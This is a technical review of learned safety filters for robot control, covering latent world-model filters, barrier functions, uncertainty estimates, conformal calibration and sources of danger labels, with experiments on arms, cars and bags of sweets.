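They first tested the method on a simulated car that has to steer around a circular obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The car's state is only three numbers, so a conventional program can compute the unsafe set on a grid, and the exact answer is known. They compared a filter that uses overhead images and the car's heading with one that learns from the exact state by the same kind of reinforcement learning. The F1 score, which combines the share of safe verdicts that are right with the share of safe states recognised, was 0.984 from images and 0.987 from the state. They then started the car in 250 states from which an exact controller can avoid the obstacle. The safety policy learned from images avoided it in 240 cases,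 and the one learned from the state in 246.

The image filter's mistakes were mostly on the cautious side. It wrongly classed 2.1 per cent of all states as unsafe and 0.3 per cent as safe, compared with 0.8 and 1.1 per cent for the filter given the exact state. This is an easy case for a camera, since the overhead image shows everything relevant and the world model had 2,000 recordings of random driving. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

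### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

In the second test, a simulated arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would make the task impossible. In one failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier recognised the fallen blocks at step 28.

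The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent already trained with a penalty for toppling a block. Nakamura and colleagues tested it from 50 starting positions, with and without their filter. They also tried SQRL, a filter that used the same world model and classifier but whose critic estimates the discounted risk of failure instead of the worst margin. The figures are percentages.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Not finished |
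|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The latent filter prevented 8 topplings in 50 attempts. If it had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. SQRL became almost useless when its limit changed from 0.1 to 0.05. The comparison includes the latent filter at only one threshold, so it doesn't show whether that filter is less sensitive to its threshold.

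On the real arm, the task policy had learned to lift a bag of sweets by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a reported reduction of 63.6 per cent. Three of those four spills lost a single sweet each, and the other lost 24 per cent of the bag. A second policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with the filter and one in 15 without it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed on two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer, probably because the world model was not trained on recordings of how they move.

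### Why a switching filter stalls

The bag results are spill counts, so a filter that kept the arm from ever lifting the bag would score perfectly. A switching filter can leave a robot stuck between its task policy and its backup policy, as happened to Goodall and Belardinelli's robot. Each time the task policy pulls the closed end of the bag up, the safety policy may undo the pull, because it was trained only to stay as far from failure as possible.

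A control barrier function avoids abrupt switching by limiting how fast a measure of safety may fall and choosing the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already trained such a function on a latent state. They learned it together with a latent model and a task policy, and used it to guide the policy's training but not to filter actions at run time. On six Safety Gym tasks, their method caused less harm after training than Safe SLAC and LAMBDA, and less harm during training on all but one task.

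Their training pushes a function to be positive in every state without harm, negative in every state with harm, and never to fall too fast. No function can satisfy all three conditions for the car at the wall, so training can only find a compromise. A gap of 2 at a speed of 3 counts as harmless, so the function must be positive there, yet every action leads to a crash, where it must be negative. The HJ value doesn't have this problem, because it is already negative in such a state. In every state where it isn't negative, some action keeps it from falling.

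*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* therefore uses the learned value as a barrier function. An action $a$ is permitted in latent state $z$ if

$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \rho\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\big), \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1,$$

where $Q$ is the critic. The action has to preserve at least a share $\rho$ of the safety that the best evasive action would preserve. Take the car at a gap of 10 and a speed of 2, with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0$. Braking leads to a value of 9, keeping the speed to 7 and accelerating to 4. The limit is 4.5, so the filter forbids accelerating and returns the nearest permitted action, which is to keep the speed. A switching filter would allow the car to accelerate and would intervene only when the next step led into the unsafe set.

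### Smooth margins and mixed data

The condition works only if the critic assigns higher values to some safe actions than to others. A classifier's output jumps from a fixed positive number to a fixed negative one at the edge of the failure set. Suppose the car's margin were +1 without a collision and −1 with a collision. Braking, keeping the speed and accelerating would then all have a value of +1 in the example. The filter would permit all three, and would again intervene at the last moment.

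LatentCBF proves an upper bound on the *Lipschitz constant* of the discounted value. A function's Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which it changes between any two points. The bound is the Lipschitz constant of the margin function times a fixed factor, which depends on the discount and on the most that one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states under the same action. If a step never increases that distance, the factor is 1. The theorem holds only if the discount times the largest multiple is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.995$, as in the paper's experiments, the distance may grow by no more than about 0.5 per cent per step. Contact between a gripper and a bag can easily separate states faster than that, and LatentCBF acknowledges that nothing guarantees the condition in a latent space.

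The theorem's bound also guarantees only that a smooth margin function gives a smooth value function. It doesn't rule out a smooth value function from a steep margin function, so the paper's claim that smooth values require smooth margins rests more on its experiments than on the proof.

To smooth the margin function, the team borrows a technique from generative adversarial networks, which are image generators trained against a classifier. Training samples random points on straight lines between the latent states of safe and failed images, and adds a penalty if the margin function's slope there differs from a small target. This needs no labels beyond safe and failed. In a simulated car task, the largest change in margin between consecutive steps fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, and the F1 score was 0.991, compared with 0.981 for the plain classifier.

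The other change is that the team takes half of the imagined rollouts from the task policy. A critic trained only on the safety policy's actions gets little data on the actions the filter has to evaluate, which are those a task policy proposes, such as dragging a bag across the table. Without this mixture, the filter on the real arm produced erratic movements and spilled in 20 per cent of trials. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) collects training data for a robot hand by running the filter, so that training includes the same mix of original and corrected actions as deployment. Either way, the filter depends on the policy it was trained with, whereas the 2025 latent filter could protect a person or any policy without retraining.

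In discrete time, finding the nearest permitted action is no longer a quadratic program, so the filter samples thousands of candidate actions from the two policies and keeps those that meet the condition. The critic can rate 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds, but predicting the next latent states with the world model took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates and ran out of memory at 50.

The main test again uses a bag of Skittles. The task policy had learned from demonstrations of both safe and unsafe grasps. The team chose three starting positions: one where the policy always spilled, one where it always succeeded, and one where its grasp varied. Each method made 20 attempts from each position. The figures are percentages.

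| Filter | Safe lifts, always spilled | Safe lifts, always succeeded | Safe lifts, varied | Spilled, all | Stalled, all | Safe lifts, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 15 | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Barrier, plain classifier | 0 | 100 | 15 | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The switching filter prevented every spill but completed no more lifts than the policy without a filter, with 23 of 60 each. LatentCBF completed 48. The barrier filter with a plain classifier did no better than switching, which is good evidence that the smooth margin matters. In the position where grasps varied, LatentCBF still stalled in 60 per cent of attempts. The team attributes some of this to the filter pushing the arm into positions that the task policy's demonstrations hadn't covered. With no spills in 60 attempts, the true spill rate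 could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

### Which image features to use

Every latent filter depends on the encoder that turns images into a latent state. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five encoders already trained on large image or video collections. They tested each one both frozen and *fine-tuned*, meaning the filter's training could change the encoder too, and compared them with encoders trained from scratch. The filters ran in three simulated tasks: a humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, a car steers around two obstacles, and, in Safety-Gymnasium's CarGoal, a small car drives to a goal among hazards.

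No encoder was best in every case. DINOv2 with a single summary vector for the whole image was the most consistent. The table shows the average number of steps in violation per episode, followed by the share of tasks completed, over 50 episodes.

| Task | No filter | DINOv2, frozen | DINOv2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4.98, 36% | 1.28, 34% | 0.42, 44% |
| Car and two obstacles | 8.18, 98% | 4.96, 98% | 0.60, 98% |
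| CarGoal | 61.06, 100% | 48.62, 44% | 30.68, 26% |

Across all the encoders, fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. On CarGoal, the fine-tuned filter still let the car spend about 31 steps per episode in hazards and kept it from reaching the goal in three-quarters of the episodes. With some frozen encoders, the filter made the robot less safe than it was without one. On the humanoid task, a filter based on R3M, an encoder trained on first-person video, had 8.14 violations per episode when it used its world model to look one step ahead, compared with 4.98 with no filter. It had 1.88 when the critic judged the proposed action directly, a difference that Tabbara and colleagues attribute to R3M's poor predictions of the next image.

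Recognising failures well didn't guarantee a good filter either. DINOv2's full set of image patches gave some of the best failure classifiers, but filters built on it never had the fewest violations in the tests that relied on the critic alone. One suggested explanation is that its very large latent state makes the value function harder to learn. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the existing world model can't be used until it is retrained.

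A world model's encoder can also leave out an obstacle that the robot has to avoid. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* with a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. A block is placed at random in the maze and appears only in the camera image. Their filter is simpler than an HJ filter, because its fallback is always to brake and a classifier predicts whether braking will still avoid contact. They prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is dangerous in one scene and harmless in the other. The filter built on the planner's latent state never distinguished between the two scenes, rejecting the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowing it in both scenes of the other 116.

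They compared three ways to use safety labels. They set each filter's threshold on held-out dangerous actions so that it would accept about 2 per cent of them. The figures are percentages. The first two columns come from recorded random actions, and the third comes from runs with the planner.

| Filter's input | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 30 | 15 | 39 |
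| Planner's latent state, world model also trained on safety labels | 32 | 12 | 32 |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16 | 3 | 72 |

Without a filter the planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11 per cent in contact with the block. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6 and 1 per cent. The first filter kept its overall 2 per cent limit but accepted 15 per cent of the dangers caused by the block, so a filter can meet an average limit and still fail to detect one kind of hazard. The experiment used one maze and one world model. If the result holds more widely, using a single latent state for both planning and safety will often be a mistake, even though it is the main convenience of a latent filter.

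### Changing what counts as failure

A latent filter learns one kind of failure, so a new rule normally requires training a new critic. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the filter an image of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets lying in a forbidden part of a table. The margin function measures how much the current latent state differs from the image's. During training in imagination, the program picks random recorded images as the forbidden outcome, so one critic learns to handle many such outcomes.

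Raw similarity between latent states was a poor measure of how close objects' positions in one image were to their positions in another, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small extra network, a projector, to make similarity reflect this. In a simulated car task with 50 different forbidden places, the filter's F1 score was 0.971, close to the 0.980 of a filter trained for one fixed place. It judged 8 per cent of unsafe states to be safe with the projector and 48 per cent without it. In a test with a real arm that sweeps chocolates across a table, the filter recognised a forbidden region between two of the regions for which they had trained fixed filters, and none of the fixed filters did.

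The user can choose any recorded image, but the filter compares images using a projector trained on labelled object positions. Given a picture of a spilled cup, it would probably respond to the cup's position rather than the spill. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claim to images like those in the world model's training data. They set the size of the forbidden region from labelled examples, with a statistical guarantee that covers the similarity measure but not the learned value that triggers the override.

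*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that follows a written rule such as "avoid the milk box". The encoder of a vision-language-action model combines the rule with the camera images. During training, the simulator supplied the exact distance to the named object as the margin. In 50 simulated scenes, an arm moving a block hit a forbidden object in 76 per cent of attempts without the filter and 46 per cent with it, but the filter also reduced the share of completed tasks from 100 to 40 per cent. A version that received exact object positions instead of images also collided in 46 per cent of attempts, so on this task the learned value was a weak point even without camera images. On a wiping task, the collision rate was 72 per cent with images and 48 per cent with exact positions.

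A filter may also have to work on a different robot, and the same gripper movement can push one arm's elbow into a shelf while another's stays clear. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) adds each arm's geometry and joint motion to the latent state and trains one HJ critic on four simulated two-armed robots. The filter reduced collisions on a fifth robot that was not in its training data, and it worked better there when trained on four robots than on one. Because the filter uses depth images and known camera positions as well as colour images, these results do not show that colour images alone would be enough.

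## What if the camera or the learned model misses the danger?

A latent safety filter relies on its latent state and its world model's predictions, and either can be wrong without any warning in the filter's output. The camera may not record the danger, or the world model may predict a harmless outcome for a situation missing from its training recordings. Most remedies make the filter more cautious, so some robots stay safe by not completing the task.

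### A hot plate that looks cold

Kim and colleagues, whose real robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate, also built a simulated version of the problem in which they know the hidden variable, heat, exactly. A small car drives on a plane with a hot disc in the middle. The car's heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises while it is on the disc and falls twice as fast once it leaves. Heat above 0.8 counts as a failure. In colour images, the car looks the same at any temperature while it is on the disc, and an overheated car looks burnt only after driving off. In infrared images, the car gets brighter as it heats up.

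In one experiment, researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared, using 4,000 recordings of random driving, and built a latent safety filter on each. They then placed a cool, stationary car on a disc where it would overheat if it stayed. The filter with infrared accelerated the car off the disc in time. The colour-only filter kept the car there, and it overheated. In the colour-only model's predictions, the car looks burnt only after it leaves the disc, so staying put is the best way to avoid a visible failure.

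Kim and colleagues measured the gap at three levels.

| Level | Measure | Colour only | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Share of uncertainty about safety removed | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Latent state | F1 score | 0.914 | 0.981 |
| Latent state | Safe states classed as unsafe, % of all | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Prediction, 16 steps ahead | F1 score | 0.927 | 0.967 |
| Prediction, 16 steps ahead | Safe states classed as unsafe, % of all | 8.9 | 3.5 |

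The first row estimates how much an image reduces uncertainty about whether the car is currently overheated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Accuracy is a poorer measure because if 10 per cent of images show an overheated car, a program that always answers "safe" is 90 per cent accurate without using the image.

The colour-only model's predictions had a respectable F1 score of 0.927, but the filter built on them failed completely. Both models wrongly predicted safety in 1.2 per cent of cases. These scores average over random driving, which probably includes few cars that sit on the disc until they overheat. A good average score therefore doesn't show that a filter will prevent the danger it was built for.

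On the real arm, Kim and colleagues tested whether the robot still needs the infrared camera after training. They trained a third world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared image as well. With this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, whereas it had mostly failed with the ordinary colour filter. The extra training could not add information to the colour images, which still removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty, but it raised the F1 score for predicting an action's outcome from 0.899 to 0.943.

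The new filter therefore learned that lifting the pan helps, but not when to lift it. On the infrared brightness scale, where failure begins at 0.75, it stepped in at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with the infrared camera stepped in at 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Because the new filter's timing varied so much, some of its lifts may have come too late, although most came earlier than necessary.

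### A bottle that may be full

Some failures are easy to recognise afterwards but hard to predict. In a second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show spilled rice but could not see inside the bottle. The shield predicted the probability of a spill for each short sequence of actions and was meant to hold the arm still if it was too high. For more than half of the sequences that caused a spill, the model that used only colour images had predicted a probability below 0.2. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

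Kim and colleagues corrected the threshold with *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the model's accuracy. They recorded the model's predicted probability for each of 50 spills and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest. If a new spill comes from the same source as these 50, its predicted probability is equally likely to hold any rank among the 51. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 6/51, or 11.8 per cent, which is within their target of 12 per cent.

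The shield is guaranteed to miss, on average, at most 12 per cent of spill-causing sequences. This guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that new spills and calibration spills are like draws from one pool. A different bottle or a new way of pouring would break this assumption. The guarantee also does not limit how many harmless pours the shield blocks. The calibrated threshold was 0.24 with the touch sensor and 0.02 without it.

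With a full bottle, the shield with touch sensing and the colour-only shield each let the arm pour in 7 of 50 trials, a rate close to the target. With an empty bottle, the shield with touch sensing allowed 30 of 50 pours and the colour-only shield allowed 9. Calibration made the colour-only shield about as safe as the other, but only by stopping the arm in most trials, even when the bottle was empty.

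### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A world model can also make wrong predictions when the camera shows the danger, if the recordings it learned from contain nothing similar. In one simulated example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a car drives into a region missing from the recordings, and the model predicts images of it jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat driving there as safe.

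Their method, UNISafe, adds an *ensemble*, a group of networks that each predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The networks train on the same recordings but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. Suppose five networks predict the height of a block, each with a spread of 1 centimetre. If all five predict 10 centimetres, the remaining spread is noise that more data would not remove. If they predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 centimetres, the recordings don't determine the answer. The uncertainty score $u$ captures this difference:

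$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k).$$

Here $\hat f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The score is the entropy of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Seo and colleagues also used conformal calibration to set the threshold $\epsilon$ above which a score counts as unfamiliar, but they calibrated on ordinary recordings. For a real arm playing Jenga, they set aside 30 recordings and found, for each, the score that only 10 per cent of its steps exceeded. Under their rule, $\epsilon$ is the 28th-lowest of these 30 values. For a new recording from the same source, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the filter flags no more than 10 per cent of its steps. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar step,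 because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything the model was not trained on.

The filter then treats an unfamiliar state like a spill or a collision, by changing the margin function $l$:

$$\tilde l(z,u) = \min\big\{\, l(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\big\}, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

The new margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same, so the safety policy learns to steer away early from both known failures and unfamiliar situations. If even the safety policy's action leads somewhere unfamiliar, the robot halts and waits for a person.

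In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with the latent filter it extends, both trained on the same 3,000 recordings. They repeated the test with blocks of varied size, weight and friction. The figures are percentages of attempts.

| Filter | Safe success | Failed | Not finished | Varied blocks: safe success | Failed | Not finished |
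|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| Latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 64 | 22 | 14 |

UNISafe's advantage over the latent filter was largest with the varied blocks, where the latent filter hardly helped. The advantage shrinks as the recordings cover more of the unsafe states. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 careful recordings in which the car never entered the unsafe set. After they added 50 random ones, UNISafe's balanced accuracy in judging states safe or unsafe was 93 per cent, against 84 for the latent filter. After they added 500, both reached 97 per cent.

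On the real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made it collapse. It fell in 8 per cent of replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with the latent filter. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but every replay was dangerous, so a filter that never let the arm move would have scored even better. A person controlling the arm remotely could still extract blocks with UNISafe running, but the paper gives no success rate.

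### When the ensemble agrees on a mistake

The ensemble's networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same error. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent type of world model that UNISafe uses. They trained it on four simulated movement tasks and started imagined rollouts from unfamiliar states. The rollouts tended to drift back to familiar parts of the latent space, where the networks agreed again, even though the real system would have ended up elsewhere. Disagreement reliably indicated that a single step was new, but not that errors had built up over many steps. UNISafe scores each step separately and its safety value keeps the worst moment of a rollout, so one high score as the rollout leaves familiar states is enough to flag it as unsafe. If that step stays below the threshold, later ones probably will too.

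*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, by Kwon, Delavari and Nam, found a similar gap in driving. It tested whether a world model in the driving simulator CARLA keeps track of an obstacle, using a small classifier trained to detect the obstacle from the latent state. Given one latent state with an obstacle and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly 85 per cent of the time when the states came from real images, and 71 per cent after 15 imagined steps. Ensemble disagreement ranked them correctly 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. The planner avoided no obstacles unless the simulator supplied their exact positions. The result comes from a single training run.

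*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) proposes training uncertainty as part of the world model's transition function, so that it accumulates along a rollout instead of fading. The paper reports safer choices and faster learning than with 17 existing methods of estimating uncertainty from predictions.

### Measuring the model's error directly

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a test case in which the whole ensemble was confidently wrong. A simulated car crossed a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. The ensemble's score barely changed when the car entered the patch, and the car hit an obstacle before UNISafe reacted.

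Cao and Bansal's filter measures its prediction error when the next image arrives. The encoder computes a latent state from the image, and the error is the distance between this state and the predicted one. The filter uses the errors so far to set the radius of a ball around the next predicted state, then bases its decision on the lowest safety value in the ball. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.30, and both this filter and an ordinary latent filter override actions below 0.15. The ordinary filter allows the action, but Cao and Bansal's filter overrides it if the worst state in the ball has a value of 0.05.

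The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a version of conformal calibration that updates at every step. With the paper's settings, it starts from the 80th percentile of past errors. The percentile rises by 4 points each time an error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 each time it doesn't. In the long run, about one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap, set from calibration recordings, keeps the ball from growing to include physically meaningless states. The filter starts with the radius at the cap, so it is most cautious before it has any errors to work from.

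Their theorem bounds the share of steps at which the true error exceeds the capped radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, this share is at most $0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T$ for a run of $T$ steps, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For 100 steps the bound is 47 per cent, so the ball could miss the true state almost half the time. The 0.1 and the 95 per cent depend on the new run being exchangeable with the calibration recordings. Cao and Bansal note that exchangeability can fail once the filter intervenes, because the recordings may contain no recovery movements. They also state that the filter has no formal safety guarantee, since the theorem covers prediction errors and not harm.

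In their main simulated test, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With an undisturbed world model, their error-based filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When they ran the world model with the wrong time step or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it kept classifying the state as unfamiliar and handing control to the safety policy until the arm could no longer recover. The error-based filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter, although it left more tasks unfinished than it had with the undisturbed model.

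Another test used a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. It consisted of 480 replays, half of throws that had originally succeeded and half of throws that had failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, UNISafe and the error-based filter both rescued many of the failing throws. With images delayed by ten steps, about two-thirds of a second, the best rival rescued half as many as the error-based filter. Replays can't stall the way a live policy does, so this test doesn't reveal UNISafe's main weakness. The search for the worst state raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for the arm to make 15 decisions per second.

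This filter can only react to mistakes that show up in later images. On Kim and colleagues' hot disc, a colour-only model would predict a car standing still, and the next image would match, so the measured error would stay small while the car overheated. Using infrared images, at least during training, solves this problem, which more checking against colour images cannot do.

### Why a calibrated filter refuses safe actions

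The rice bottle example shows that calibration can limit missed dangers for almost any model, but a weaker model makes the filter refuse more actions. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters for a ball in a maze and worked out how much of this caution is unavoidable for a filter that relies on the latent state.

A filter has to make the same decision whenever the latent state and proposed action are the same. Two recorded latent states are never exactly the same, so Mootz and colleagues group similar ones. They divide the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 groups, which makes 900 *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous action.

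Suppose there are 1,000 safe actions. Of these, 500 lie in cells without hazards, 300 share a cell with one hazard, and 200 share a cell with 50 hazards. The overlap is 50 per cent, because 500 of the safe actions share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard has to refuse all 500. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is always the minimum share of safe actions that such a filter refuses.

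The overlap was 96 to 97 per cent for the planner's latent state and 94 to 96 per cent when the world model also trained on safety labels. It was 44 to 46 per cent for a separate encoder trained on safety labels alone. A general reason, which Wang and colleagues give in their survey of world-model safety, is that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something needed to choose a safe action. The overlap depends on the number of clusters. With 200 clusters it fell to 37 per cent for the separate encoder and to about 80 per cent or slightly more for the other two, so overlap can be used to rank latent states only when the number of clusters is the same.

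The filters that Mootz and colleagues deploy use a trained classifier, which can separate actions within a cell. They calibrate it on one hazardous action from each of 598 recordings. For a target of 2 per cent, the threshold is the 11th-lowest hazard score, since 11/599 is 1.8 per cent. Their theorem has two parts:

- A new hazardous action gets past the filter with a probability of at most 2 per cent. This requires that the encoder and classifier were fixed before calibration, and that the new hazard is exchangeable with the calibration hazards.
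- If braking also keeps the ball safe from every state the method counts as recoverable, the ball leaves those states in one step with a probability of at most 2 per cent.

The limit applies to each hazardous proposal, not to a whole run. If a planner proposed 30 independent hazards, the chance of at least one getting through could be as high as 45 per cent. Even a useless classifier can meet the limit, but it would refuse more safe actions.

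In the earlier comparison, the filter on the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. The table extends that comparison to stricter and looser targets and shows the percentage of safe actions refused. In the last row, the same kind of classifier receives the exact state of the ball and the block.

| Filter's input | 0.2% of hazards accepted | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
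|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 66.8 | 40.2 | 30.2 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 64.3 | 42.7 | 31.8 | 19.6 | 4.2 |
| Separate encoder | 28.0 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Exact state | 60.0 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 16.3 | 5.0 |

The separate encoder's lead grows as the target gets stricter and disappears at 20 per cent. The encoder also beat the exact state, which contains everything relevant, so missing information alone can't explain the refusals. A small classifier can apparently separate safe from hazardous actions more easily when the encoder has already arranged the information for that purpose.

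The hazards used for calibration came from random actions, but a planner proposes different actions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the runs in which the planner steered the ball. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Caution that follows the policy's confidence

All of these filters estimate how reliable the world model or the filter itself is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) instead adjusts the filter according to how familiar the situation is to the task policy. The paper tests this on a simulated racing car with a laser scanner and no camera. The policy trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then drove tracks with sharp corners in both directions.

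A network trained to reconstruct the policy's usual scans measures confidence. If it reconstructs the current scan badly, confidence is low. The filter is a control barrier function, with the clearance to the track's edge as $h$:

$$h_{t+1} - h_t \ge -\gamma\, h_t.$$

The car may lose at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its clearance in one step, and $\gamma$ rises with confidence from 0.08 to 0.55. With 1 metre of clearance, that is up to 8 centimetres at no confidence and 55 at full confidence. The filter's equations assume normal grip. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps per method with normal grip and 60 on a slippery track, without changing the equations.

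| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, s | Crashes, slippery | Lap time, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | – |
| Always cautious (0.08) | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Always permissive (0.55) | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Follows confidence | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

As long as the grip matches the filter's equations, every setting of $\gamma$ has the same safety guarantee, so the policy's confidence affects only speed. On the slippery track, the guarantee no longer applies, and adjusting $\gamma$ helps only if that confidence drops where the filter's equations are wrong.

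That condition held here partly by luck. The scanner cannot measure grip, but the policy was unfamiliar with the sharp corners, where low grip mattered most. On a familiar corner with oil on the road, confidence would stay high, and the filter would be most permissive where its equations were wrong. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary and have not yet tested the method on a real car.

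## Where do the danger labels come from?

Even calibrated filters learn what counts as harm from labelled examples, as do methods that use cost limits or world models. A simulator can label every step automatically, but when only images are available, a person or another network has to label them.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) recorded 256 episodes of 100 steps each, or 25,600 frames, to prepare labels for a small wheeled robot. The table compares five ways to label that many frames.

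| Source of the label | Human judgements needed | Marks danger before contact? | Works outside a simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's contact flag | 0 | No | Only with contact sensors |
| Simulator's exact distance to obstacles | 0 | Yes | No |
| A person labels every frame | 25,600 | If told to mark near misses | Yes |
| A person labels every episode | 256 | No | Yes |
| A vision-language model scores every frame | 0 | Perhaps | Yes |

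At two seconds per frame, one person could label the set in about 14 hours. Teams have done comparable work for FOSP's real arm and for latent safety filters. Labelling every step of a long training run would take far longer. At the same pace, one person would need nearly a year of nonstop work to label the 15 million steps used to train SafeVLA's object-finding policy.

### What a collision flag leaves out

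A contact flag stays at zero until the robot or car touches something, so a car that clears a barrier by 2 metres gets the same label as one that clears it by 2 centimetres or one that will hit it at the next step. Contact is also rare. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) recorded 25,000 frames of a simulated racing car on each of two tracks and found a nonzero cost in 83 frames on one and 269 on the other.

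A cost critic can still learn to predict collisions from these flags if its training data contains enough collisions. *SafeDojo* trains its contact head on the simulator's flags, so the head learns to predict contact a few steps ahead, but the Lagrange multiplier changes only after an episode ends.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

A vision-language model might detect the danger earlier. CLIP, released in 2021, is a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One turns an image into a vector, the other turns a sentence into a vector, and the similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image and sentence match. CLIP can therefore detect a hazard by comparing a camera image with a sentence such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle", without anyone training a separate hazard detector.

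Tetteh and Fleming's method, VLM-Safe-RL, adds CLIP to PPO-Lagrangian. It compares each rendered image with four sentences describing good driving and four describing danger. The good-driving score, weighted by how clearly the image matches one group better than the other, becomes a small bonus on the reward. The danger score goes into the multiplier update, which uses

$$\big(\hat{J}_c - d\big) + 0.01\,\big(\bar{c}_{\text{vlm}} - 0.5\big)$$

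in place of the cost excess alone. Here $\bar{c}_{\text{vlm}}$ is the danger score averaged over the episodes in a batch. The policy itself never receives an image. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, it acts on 259 measured numbers, so the experiment tests images as a source of labels and not as a policy's input.

The danger term was too small to matter. On the racing task the average score was 0.624, so the term added about 0.001, while the gap between cost and budget was typically 15. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the updates from 189 training runs with the term removed, the multiplier never changed by more than 0.00036. A larger weight wouldn't solve the underlying problem, which is that averaging over a whole batch discards the order of events. Even a perfect collision forecast would therefore only shift the cost budget slightly.

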